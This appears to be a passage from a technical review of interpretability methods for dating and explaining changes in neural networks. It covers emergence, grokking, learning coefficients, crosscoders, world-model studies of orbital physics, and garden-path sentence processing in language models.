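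Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument against reports that abilities appear suddenly in larger models. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. It also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output.

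Other tests have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with the probability of the correct choice, and performance still rose sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even with a continuous measure of error.

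The objection does not explain away the abrupt formation of induction heads, because the benefit from context is a difference between two continuous losses and the bump is visible in the training loss itself. But the choice of metric can shift the apparent timing of the change a little. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures that all changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy at recalling a repeated token rose slightly later than the rest. Accuracy can lag because it counts only the model's top prediction, so it stays at zero even when the right token moves from last place among 50,257 to second.

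The objection doesn't apply to grokking either, because test loss is continuous and still drops suddenly. The progress measures show that a real jump in behaviour can follow thousands of epochs of gradual change inside the network. Researchers dating a change of frame would therefore have to say which quantity they are dating, because a new frame could begin to affect the activations long before it determines the network's answers.

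### Finding stages without knowing the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished algorithm before they could calculate their progress measures. The *local learning coefficient*, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, can be calculated without knowing the algorithm. It measures how freely the weights can vary without making the network worse.

Let w* be a set of weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

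V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient and *c* and *m* are other constants. In a network with a single weight and a loss of w², the acceptable weights form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that more of the possible changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected, and researchers often read it as a sign of a simpler model.

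Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real network, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by

λ̂(w*) = nβ [ E ℓ_n(w) − ℓ_n(w*) ].

Here ℓ_n is the average loss on *n* examples, and E is an average over weights *w* that a random search visits near w*. The setting β controls how strongly the search is biased toward low loss, and another setting keeps it close to w*. If the search easily finds other weights with low loss, the difference in brackets is small and so is the estimate. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training anyway and got stable values.

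They plotted the estimate for two small transformers and used its plateaus to divide training into stages. The first transformer was a language model with about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps it learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. The early heads of the induction circuit developed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads themselves between 8,500 and 17,000. Parts of the circuit had already begun to connect during the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. The researchers found nothing that corresponded to a fifth stage.

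The second network received pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. At first it ignored the examples in its context, but it learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. In two later stages it kept improving on typical examples while getting worse on unusually large inputs. The coefficient fell during these stages, and many weights in one part of the network shrank to zero. Someone watching only the test loss would have seen steady progress.

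This evidence comes from two small networks, and the match between stages and circuits is a correlation. Hoogland and colleagues expect the coefficient to show only large-scale changes, and they note that researchers still have to interpret any change they detect this way. Judged by the five tests, the method helps establish when a change happened but not what changed. Later researchers have tried to narrow this gap by estimating the coefficient for single parts of a network or for particular kinds of data, which indicates where a change happened and which texts it concerns. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) also uses the coefficient as its main tool, to follow networks as they learn to sort lists.

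### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders give more detail about content, but they are awkward to use on a series of checkpoints. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 in the first has no connection with feature 500 in the second. Matching features by hand is unreliable, because even two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can learn partly different features.

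A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. In the version used by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, each checkpoint *c* processes the same text and produces an activation x_c. The crosscoder combines these activations into one list of feature strengths **f**, and then rebuilds each activation from that shared list:

f = ReLU( Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc ),  x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c.

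ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec convert activations into dictionary features and back, and each checkpoint has its own pair. Training minimizes the total error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each feature has the same number throughout but a separate output vector for each checkpoint. If the vector is long for a late checkpoint and close to zero for an early one, the feature emerged between them. The standard method does not force any feature to belong to only one checkpoint, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes, so researchers judge this afterwards from the vectors' lengths.

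A feature can be present without doing anything useful, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would harm a model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms. They then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total across all checkpoints. The table gives some of the results for Pythia, an open model with a billion parameters, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

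| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model came to rely less on features tied to particular words or word pieces and more on features for whole grammatical classes. Its accuracy on these tests rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens and then levelled off, but its features kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features gradually replaced features for single languages, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

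Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints, so they could date a feature's appearance only roughly, to somewhere between two of them. They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of activations, so they used the crosscoder to explain transitions that simpler measures had already found. They also labelled features by hand and approximated the effect of removing them.

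Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also applied crosscoders to pre-training. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They describe two phases, in which the model first learns statistics of the text and then learns features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) extends the method to all the checkpoints of a run at once, but covers only the weights that turn a model's final vector into scores for the next token. Each feature has an output vector for every checkpoint, so researchers can watch it grow or fade instead of comparing a few snapshots.

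### Skills that build on one another

One network can learn some skills suddenly and others gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found this in a small transformer that was given lists of facts such as "dc = c", in which each letter stands for an element of a hidden mathematical structure called a group. The letters' meanings change from list to list, so the network has to infer them from the facts. From "dc = c", for example, it can infer that *d* leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition, so "dp" must equal *p*.

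The network learned its skills in the same order across training runs. It first learned where the equals signs and commas go, and then which letters belong to the same group. Loss then dropped sharply when it learned to copy an answer from an earlier fact and, soon afterwards, to copy it when the two letters were in reverse order. Its abilities to recognise the zero-like element and to rule out impossible answers developed together, more gradually. Last, it learned to chain several facts, which it managed only about 60% of the time.

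Todd and colleagues checked several of these mechanisms by intervening on them. Copying depended almost entirely on one attention head. When they patched its activation from a list with a copyable answer into one without, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also helped with a skill the network learned later, handling the zero-like element, by lowering the score of the letter that stood for it.

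Although some of the hidden groups amount to modular addition, these networks did not learn the circular representation that Nanda and colleagues found, because a fixed position on a circle doesn't help when a letter's meaning keeps changing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can produce different circuits even with fixed numbers. Progress measures built for one network may therefore not work on another.

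### Dating a change and explaining it

Researchers usually identify transitions by looking at a curve. Statistical change-point tests use a rule instead. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied two such tests to the checkpoints of a small language model. They used 67 classes of paired sentences, such as "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?" and the ungrammatical "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" At each checkpoint, they calculated the gap δ between how improbable the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were under the model.

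The first test, CUSUM, compares the average gap after each checkpoint *t* with the average up to it:

CUSUM_t = | mean(δ after t) − mean(δ up to t) |.

The checkpoint with the largest value is the estimated date of the change. The second test, from the ruptures software library, splits the curve into segments that are as uniform as possible. This test can also respond to a change in spread.

CUSUM and ruptures often disagree. For nine classes in which the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it, CUSUM put the change at update 20,367 on average and ruptures at 6,994, in a run of 30,800 updates. For one class of questions, the dates were 350 and 9,750. This is partly because CUSUM, used this way, always returns a date, since even a curve with no real change has a largest value somewhere. The tests were also applied only to the model's preferences between sentences. They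 would work just as well on an internal quantity, such as a prefix-matching score or the length of a crosscoder's output vector, but their disagreement suggests that a date from a single test is unreliable. In 24 of the 67 classes, the model settled early on the ungrammatical sentences and never recovered, so a clear transition can also be to the wrong preference.

A date does not explain what happened. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose that any sufficiently large shift in behaviour should get an explanation of its own. If B(M_t) is a model's score on some behaviour at version *t*, a behavioural shift occurs when

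‖B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})‖ > ε,

with the threshold ε chosen for the application. In their invented example, three versions of a medical assistant correctly tell users to seek urgent help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second update counts as a shift. An explanation must then cover the model before the update, the model after it, and the update itself. Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten requirements for it. Among other things, it should say when the responsible factors first appeared, show by intervention that they cause the new behaviour, and rule out changes that any similar update would have produced.

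They tried this on a real model by fine-tuning one copy on bad medical advice and, as a control, a second copy in the same way on good advice. Recommendations of urgent care fell significantly in the first copy and did not change significantly in the second. When they patched activations from the original model into a late layer of the first copy, recommendations recovered by 11.8 percentage points. Patching an early layer did not restore them significantly. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on both versions. Of the 20 features that fine-tuning had changed most, eight had become weaker. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so anyone who studied only the finished model would probably have overlooked them.

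The placebo would be a good control for specificity in studies of frames. The threshold is less suitable because its result depends on how often checkpoints are saved. A score that rises by 5 points at each of twelve checkpoints never counts as a shift, but it would if the developers had saved only every third checkpoint. The definition also depends on behaviour, so it would not have flagged the changes in Pythia's features that occurred after accuracy levelled off.

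Nearly all these methods detect a transition only after it has happened. CUSUM needs checkpoints from both sides of the change, and a crosscoder needs a checkpoint in which the new feature already exists. Restricted loss starts to fall long before test loss does, but Nanda and colleagues could not use it as an early warning because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. They say they could not have predicted when grokking would occur. The local learning coefficient can be estimated during training, but a plateau is recognisable only once the curve has begun to move again. Only the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts when a transition will happen before training begins.

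### Why a new skill need not be a new frame

A model can acquire a skill without losing anything it had already learned. Induction heads improve predictions on almost any text that repeats itself, so they would score highly on a test of breadth that only counted changed predictions. But a model that can copy "Dursleys" from an earlier sentence can still classify the Earth either as a planet or as something else. A change of frame would require the network to interpret the same inputs through one set of categories before the change and another set after it.

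Grokking comes closer to a paradigm shift, because the network stops recalling the answers to the training pairs and starts calculating them. But the memorised answers did not cover the other 70% of pairs, so the circuit did not replace an earlier general account of addition. A stronger case would involve two competing theories that cover the same data, which the next section discusses.

Pythia's grammar features suggest the opposite possibility, that a network can rearrange its categories without gaining a new skill. Between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but it came to rely partly on features for broader grammatical classes. A researcher who watched only for jumps in performance would have missed this. It is still weak evidence for a change of frame, because Bayazit and colleagues traced the features one at a time and left changes in whole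 circuits to future work.

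## Can a network be seen exchanging one theory of its data for another?

Two theories account for the same data on planetary orbits. Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton later explained this motion by a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Either theory can predict where a planet will be next, so a network's accurate predictions do not show which theory it has learned, if any.

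### Accurate orbits, nonsensical gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' next positions from their past ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

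To find out whether the model had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on small new tasks and studied how it extrapolated. A model that organises orbits by position, velocity and mass should extrapolate by those quantities. This model's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses yielded Newton's law every time.

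Two later papers dispute what this failure means. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the activations it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that linear probes on the unaltered network recovered the inverse-square pattern, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The deeper layers had discarded speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and relied on constants such as mass. This is a good reason not to treat fine-tuning as a neutral test, but the probes don't show whether the original network used the information.

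Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this badly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A network cannot calculate gravity without accurate distances.

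### Kepler or Newton

Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on coordinates entered as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to make the networks more robust to their own errors. The networks still did not learn Newton's theory until the researchers shortened the context, the number of past positions each network received as input.

Newton's theory needs only two positions. If **r**(t) is the planet's position relative to the Sun and Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

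**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + (Δt)² **a**(t),

where **a**(t) = −GM **r**/|**r**|³ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose that GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it by (−1, 0), which shifts the prediction by 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

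A network that used Kepler's theory would instead fit an ellipse to all the positions so far and continue along it, which would not require the force. It would need the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the Sun and is longer when the ellipse is more elongated.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for both sets of quantities and took the best result from any layer. With a context of 2 positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape. Between those lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian as the context grew. The Keplerian networks also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to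 noise. Training for accuracy therefore did not favor the deeper, Newtonian theory.

The losing theory remained partly decodable in both cases. This is unsurprising, since a planet's position determines the force on it, and two successive positions nearly determine its whole orbit. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) found that even in untrained networks, some functions of the activations correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. Someone who probed the 100-position network only for force might see an R² of 0.9 and call the network Newtonian. Comparing the two theories gives stronger evidence, but even this comparison relies on probes alone, without an intervention.

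These experiments also do not show a network changing its theory, because Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each context length and compared the trained networks. To test for such a change, researchers would track both scores across the checkpoints of a single network, perhaps shortening its context partway through training.

### Adding physical systems one at a time

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, followed networks as their data changed. They built a network called MASS that learns several physical systems at once. For each system, a small subnetwork takes a position *x* and a velocity *y* and produces a single number, S(x, y). The next layer calculates derivatives of S and multiplies them in different combinations to make 172 candidate terms. A final layer predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms. Each system has its own S,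 but they all share the final layer, so MASS has to learn one rule for computing acceleration from S that works for every system.

Physics has two standard recipes of this kind. Let T be kinetic energy (the energy of motion) and V potential energy (such as the energy stored in a stretched spring), and let subscripts denote derivatives. In the Hamiltonian recipe,

S = T + V and acceleration = −S_x.

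In the Lagrangian recipe,

S = T − V and acceleration = (S_x − S_xy y) / S_yy.

For a simple spring, T is y²/2 and V is x²/2. The Hamiltonian recipe gives −x. In the Lagrangian recipe, S_x is −x, S_xy is 0 and S_yy is 1, which also gives −x. The two theories therefore make the same predictions and differ only in the sign in front of V. Fu and colleagues used this difference to classify the networks. They approximated each learned function by c₁T + c₂V and counted a network as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite.

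The researchers first trained the networks on the spring alone. Every 10,000 steps they added another system while continuing to train on the old ones. They added a pendulum, gravity, a spring obeying Einstein's relativity, and two invented systems, in that order. They repeated this from many random starting points, called seeds. When the networks had seen only the spring, or the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% were Hamiltonian. From gravity onwards, most were Lagrangian.

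This resembles a change of frame more closely than anything in the orbit experiments. The networks still had to predict the spring and the pendulum, and all the systems share the final layer, so a change to it affects every system at once. The earlier theory could also leave traces. In one network that Fu and colleagues examined, the surviving terms depended heavily on *x*, which they attribute to its early training on the spring. Starting with harder systems produced a different emphasis.

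The sign test is crude because it counts a network with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01 as Hamiltonian and one with c₂ = −0.01 as Lagrangian, although they have learned almost the same function. Fu and colleagues report that many of the learned functions lay near this border. They also give the proportion of seeds on each side after each stage, but these proportions don't show when any particular network switched.

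A more demanding test is whether the network's 172 weighted terms can be combined to reproduce the terms of each theory. The table gives the R² of these fits, including one for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another).

| System | Lagrangian fit | Hamiltonian fit |
|---|---|---|
| relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| first invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
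| double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The double pendulum separates the theories clearly, but the relativistic spring hardly does. For that spring S_xy is zero, so the Lagrangian recipe also reduces to a single term and the fit has less to distinguish. The Lagrangian theory's R² of 0.9999 is therefore not strong evidence for it over its rival, which scores nearly the same.

The experiment's design also favoured the switch. Hamilton's equations describe how momentum changes, whereas MASS had to predict how velocity changes. In some of the harder systems, momentum and velocity are not proportional, so the simple Hamiltonian method fails. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates prevented the Hamiltonian theory from reaching a low loss, which makes the switch less surprising. But this cannot fully explain the switch, because it came with the gravity problem, where momentum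 and velocity were still equivalent and the Hamiltonian method still gave the right acceleration.

### A switch visible in a circuit

MASS could use either recipe because its designers had supplied the necessary terms. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a switch in a more ordinary network, a transformer with two attention layers. Each input contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third that the network had to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

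The network could therefore copy the label beside the matching character in its context, or use the label it learned in training to choose between the two shown. To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels. If character X had label 24 in training but now appeared beside 25, a network that copied from the context would output 25, and one that relied on the learned label would output 24.

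Early in training, the network mostly copied from the context, and by the end it answered from memory. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance moved towards memory. The context strategy used the induction circuit described in the previous section. When the network switched, the second-layer heads kept doing almost the same job, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

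By combining weights from different checkpoints, the researchers confirmed that the change in the first layer caused the switch. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at a chosen checkpoint and continued training the second, the network kept the mixture of strategies it had at that point.

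This is better evidence on timing and cause than the orbit experiments or MASS provide. It is less clear that the network exchanged one theory for another, because it sorted the characters into the same classes throughout and changed only where it got their labels. The result also complicates attempts to detect a change of frame by looking for new components. The induction heads remained in place while the strategy that used them changed, so finding them in a network does not establish which strategy it is using.

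### Why give up a solution that works?

A network may abandon a strategy that was already producing correct answers. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such switches as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer must predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Training uses a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mixture of colours. A *memorising* solution works out which of these urns the balls came from. A *generalising* solution estimates the mixture from the colours drawn so far, as if any mixture were possible. The memorising solution predicts better on the training urns but is more complex, because it must store all their mixtures.

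In a slightly simplified notation, the balance between them after N training steps is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in loss and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the evidence from training accumulates. The memorising solution's share of the network's prediction is then 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the generalising solution supplies the rest.

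If γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔC is 10, then η = 0.1√N − 10. At step 2,500, η is −5 and the memorising solution has a share of 0.7%. At step 10,000, the two solutions have equal shares. By step 22,500, η is 5 and the memorising solution has 99.3%. Its small advantage accumulates until it outweighs the complexity penalty, even though the data and the difference in loss per prediction stay the same throughout. If a larger collection of urns doubled the penalty to 20, the crossover would move to step 40,000, four times as late.

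Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants and could then predict the transformers' outputs closely throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. In a second task, the average R² was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more readily, as if they paid a smaller penalty for complexity. (The order here is the reverse of grokking, in which memorised answers come first.)

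On this account, a network can change its solution without meeting anything like Kuhn's anomalies. MASS is closer to Kuhn's story because the old recipe could not handle at least some of the new systems. Adding a system can change ΔL in the equation suddenly, instead of letting a constant advantage build up. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test their equation on MASS, so this connection is only plausible.

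The equation also describes only the network's behaviour. It can predict, without access to the weights, when the network's outputs will begin to resemble those of another solution, but it does not identify the parts of the network that carry out either solution.

### Knowing the candidates beforehand

All of these studies relied on candidates that people already understood. Liu and colleagues could probe for force because Newton had defined it, and they list this dependence as a limitation. Fu and colleagues needed the formulas for T and V, and the equation for the urns compares two solutions the researchers had already written down. If a network moved from Kepler's theory to one that no physicist had thought of, the scores for orbit shape might fall without a rise in any other score to show what had replaced it.

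*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) had the same difficulty. The researchers gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later ones. The network had to summarise each observation in two numbers, which could change only by a constant amount at each time step. It learned to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. But it had no working Earth-centred theory to give up, so it did not repeat Copernicus's revolution. The constraint also favoured the Sun-based angles. In the simulation the planets moved on circles at a steady rate, so these angles changed by constant amounts, while Mars as seen from Earth sometimes moved backwards. The researchers recognised what the network had learned by plotting its two numbers against the Sun-based angles, which they could do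 only because they already knew Copernicus's theory.

The assumptions can also enter through the network's design. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a network fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had built elliptical orbits around the Sun into the system, so it only had to choose among ellipses. A second version without this assumption fitted curves to the observed angles and gave no estimate of the eccentricity. Freeborn points out that Kepler, too, searched a limited range of shapes.

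Iten and colleagues suggest a way to study a representation without a specific theory in mind, which is to count how many numbers the network needs. In their simulated quantum experiments, prediction errors fell as they allowed the network more internal numbers, until it had two for one qubit (the basic unit of quantum information) or six for a pair. These are also the numbers of quantities needed to describe those states. Such a count could reveal that a network had moved to a theory with more variables, but not what the variables were.

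Singh and colleagues found their network using a strategy they had not expected. Earlier work had contrasted copying from the context with recalling answers from memory regardless of context. Their network did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context, so its final strategy could not be pure recall. By varying what the context contained, they found that the strategy was a hybrid, in which the network chose a remembered label only if that label appeared in the context. They identified this strategy through behavioural tests before tracing it to particular attention heads.

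Bao searched the activations more directly. He trained a network on videos of a swinging pendulum without giving it any physical quantities, then looked for a polynomial, built from 12 directions in its activations, that stayed nearly constant during each swing but differed between swings. In three trained networks, the polynomial's value correlated with the pendulum's energy at between 0.967 and 0.975. He found no comparable quantity in networks trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy. Bao also nudged the activations to keep the quantity constant while the network predicted 50 steps ahead, which reduced the error by about 3% in all three networks. Most random constraints of the same kind increased the error, but in one of the three networks, some reduced it more than Bao's constraint did.

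Bao had to assume that something was conserved, but not that it was energy. He used the textbook formula only afterwards, to identify what he had found. He applied the method to finished networks. If it were run on successive checkpoints, it might show one conserved quantity replacing another before anyone had named the second, although it would miss any change of theory that didn't change the conserved quantities.

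## Can features and circuits show which reading of a text a model has adopted?

The networks in the last two sections adopted new methods when training changed their weights. A trained language model can also reinterpret a text as it processes it, and then only its activations change. This can happen within a single sentence. In "After the politician signed the bill was ...", most readers first take "the bill" to be what the politician signed. The word "was" shows that "the bill" is instead the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this kind of sentence a *garden-path sentence*.

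Two readings of "the bill" differ far less than two interpretive frames do. They differ in the grammatical role of one phrase, and the model's other assumptions about bills can stay the same. But researchers know beforehand what both readings are and which word decides between them, so these sentences are a good test of whether the tools can follow a reinterpretation at all.

### Both readings at once

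Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, stopped such sentences just before the deciding word and compared the probabilities of two continuations. If the sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which "the bill" is the object of "signed", and "was" fits the reading in which it is the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70m, a very small open model, preferred the comma. In a second type of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop fits the object reading and "was" fits the subject reading. Here the model preferred "was".

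Hanna and Mueller then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that influenced these preferences. They found 65 for the politician type and 155 for the guitarist type, and labelled them all by hand. Most detect a single word, such as "the", which should not favour either reading. The later layers have more grammatical features. One is active on objects, another on the subjects of certain clauses, and another wherever a subordinate clause could end. The model therefore relies partly on syntax and partly on cues with no obvious connection to it. The list of features is also incomplete. A circuit that reproduced the whole model's preference would score 1 for faithfulness, but these circuits scored 3.48 for the politician type and 0.20 for the guitarist type.

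The researchers tested the grammatical features by changing them while the model processed the sentences. In the politician sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". "Was" then became the more likely next word. The opposite changes switched the guitarist sentences to the object reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. This shows that the grammatical features affect the model's choice of next word, although 2.0 is well above their average activation in the original sentences, which was between 0.27 and 0.41.

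Those averages cover features for both readings, and on the ambiguous sentences more than half of the features for each reading were active. A separate probe for grammatical relations also gave some probability to each. So the model has not adopted one reading before the deciding word, and a detector designed to output only one would hide this. A change of frame might look similar, with the balance shifting between two sets of features that are both active throughout.

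### What remains of the first reading

When a model reaches the deciding word, it could *repair* its first reading by re-weighing the grammatical features it has already computed, or it could *reanalyse* the sentence from more basic features. Hanna and Mueller looked for both by asking models questions about completed sentences. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia performed at chance, so they used the larger Gemma 2 2B, which answered 83% of questions correctly for the guitarist type and 71% for the politician type.

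The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those that had shaped the model's expectations mid-sentence (0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type), and changing the earlier grammatical features hardly affected the answers. Many of the most influential features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that are active on phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller found no repair and no new grammatical analysis, though they could not rule out that the model reanalyses somewhere. For detection, the earlier features lack breadth because they controlled how the sentence would continue but had little influence on what the model later answered about it.

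People probably do reanalyse. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested models that build explicit grammatical analyses, and limited how many analyses each model could keep open. The models predicted more difficulty at the deciding word when they kept fewer analyses open, but even the largest predicted effects were orders of magnitude smaller than those in human readers.

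A transformer cannot go back and revise what it has computed. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", it computes the activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and they stay in the context unchanged for later tokens to read. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether the abandoned reading goes on influencing the model. After a garden-path sentence, Ding measured how strongly the model expected the same structure in a new one:

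L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby).

A high value means that the model expects "the baby" to be the object of "washed". But the first sentence could raise L just by lacking a comma or by containing the verb "hunted". Ding therefore compared versions with "hunted" and "slept", each with and without a comma after the verb:

A = (L_hunted − L_slept, both without comma) − (L_hunted − L_slept, both with comma).

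The remainder, A, depends on both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions under which readers misread the sentence. Across 22 models, A averaged 0.72. Because L is a difference between natural logarithms, this roughly doubles the odds of the object reading (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). The effect was 76% as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

The correction also changed the model's later predictions. The more surprising the deciding word was, the less probability the model gave to an object in another garden-path sentence. Activation patching showed that the two effects came from different tokens. The abandoned reading influenced how the model processed later text through the activations at "the deer", and replacing these activations removed almost all of that influence in models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. The change in predictions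 came from the tokens after "the deer".

If a conversation moves from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, the context may similarly contain activations from both. A detector that averaged over the whole conversation would find a mixture. Finding the old frame at an early token would not show that the model still used it, and the old frame's influence may also come from later tokens. Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrected. The old value kept affecting predictions in 8 of 9 models, and in most of them this influence came through positions after the original statement.

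### Features that last longer than a word

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is poorly designed for finding anything that lasts. It rewrites the activation at each token separately, and its training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty token by token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to a statistical assumption about the feature strengths **z** at different tokens:

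P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

In a language model, the features at one token carry information about the features at the next, but ordinary autoencoders are trained as if they did not. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. An ordinary autoencoder can still learn a feature that stays active for a paragraph, because the activations contain context, but nothing in its training encourages this.

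Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

x_t = x_predictable,t + x_new,t.

An attention layer builds the predictable part of the current token's activation from earlier tokens, using the current token to determine which ones matter. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the rest. Trained on Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens, the method reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

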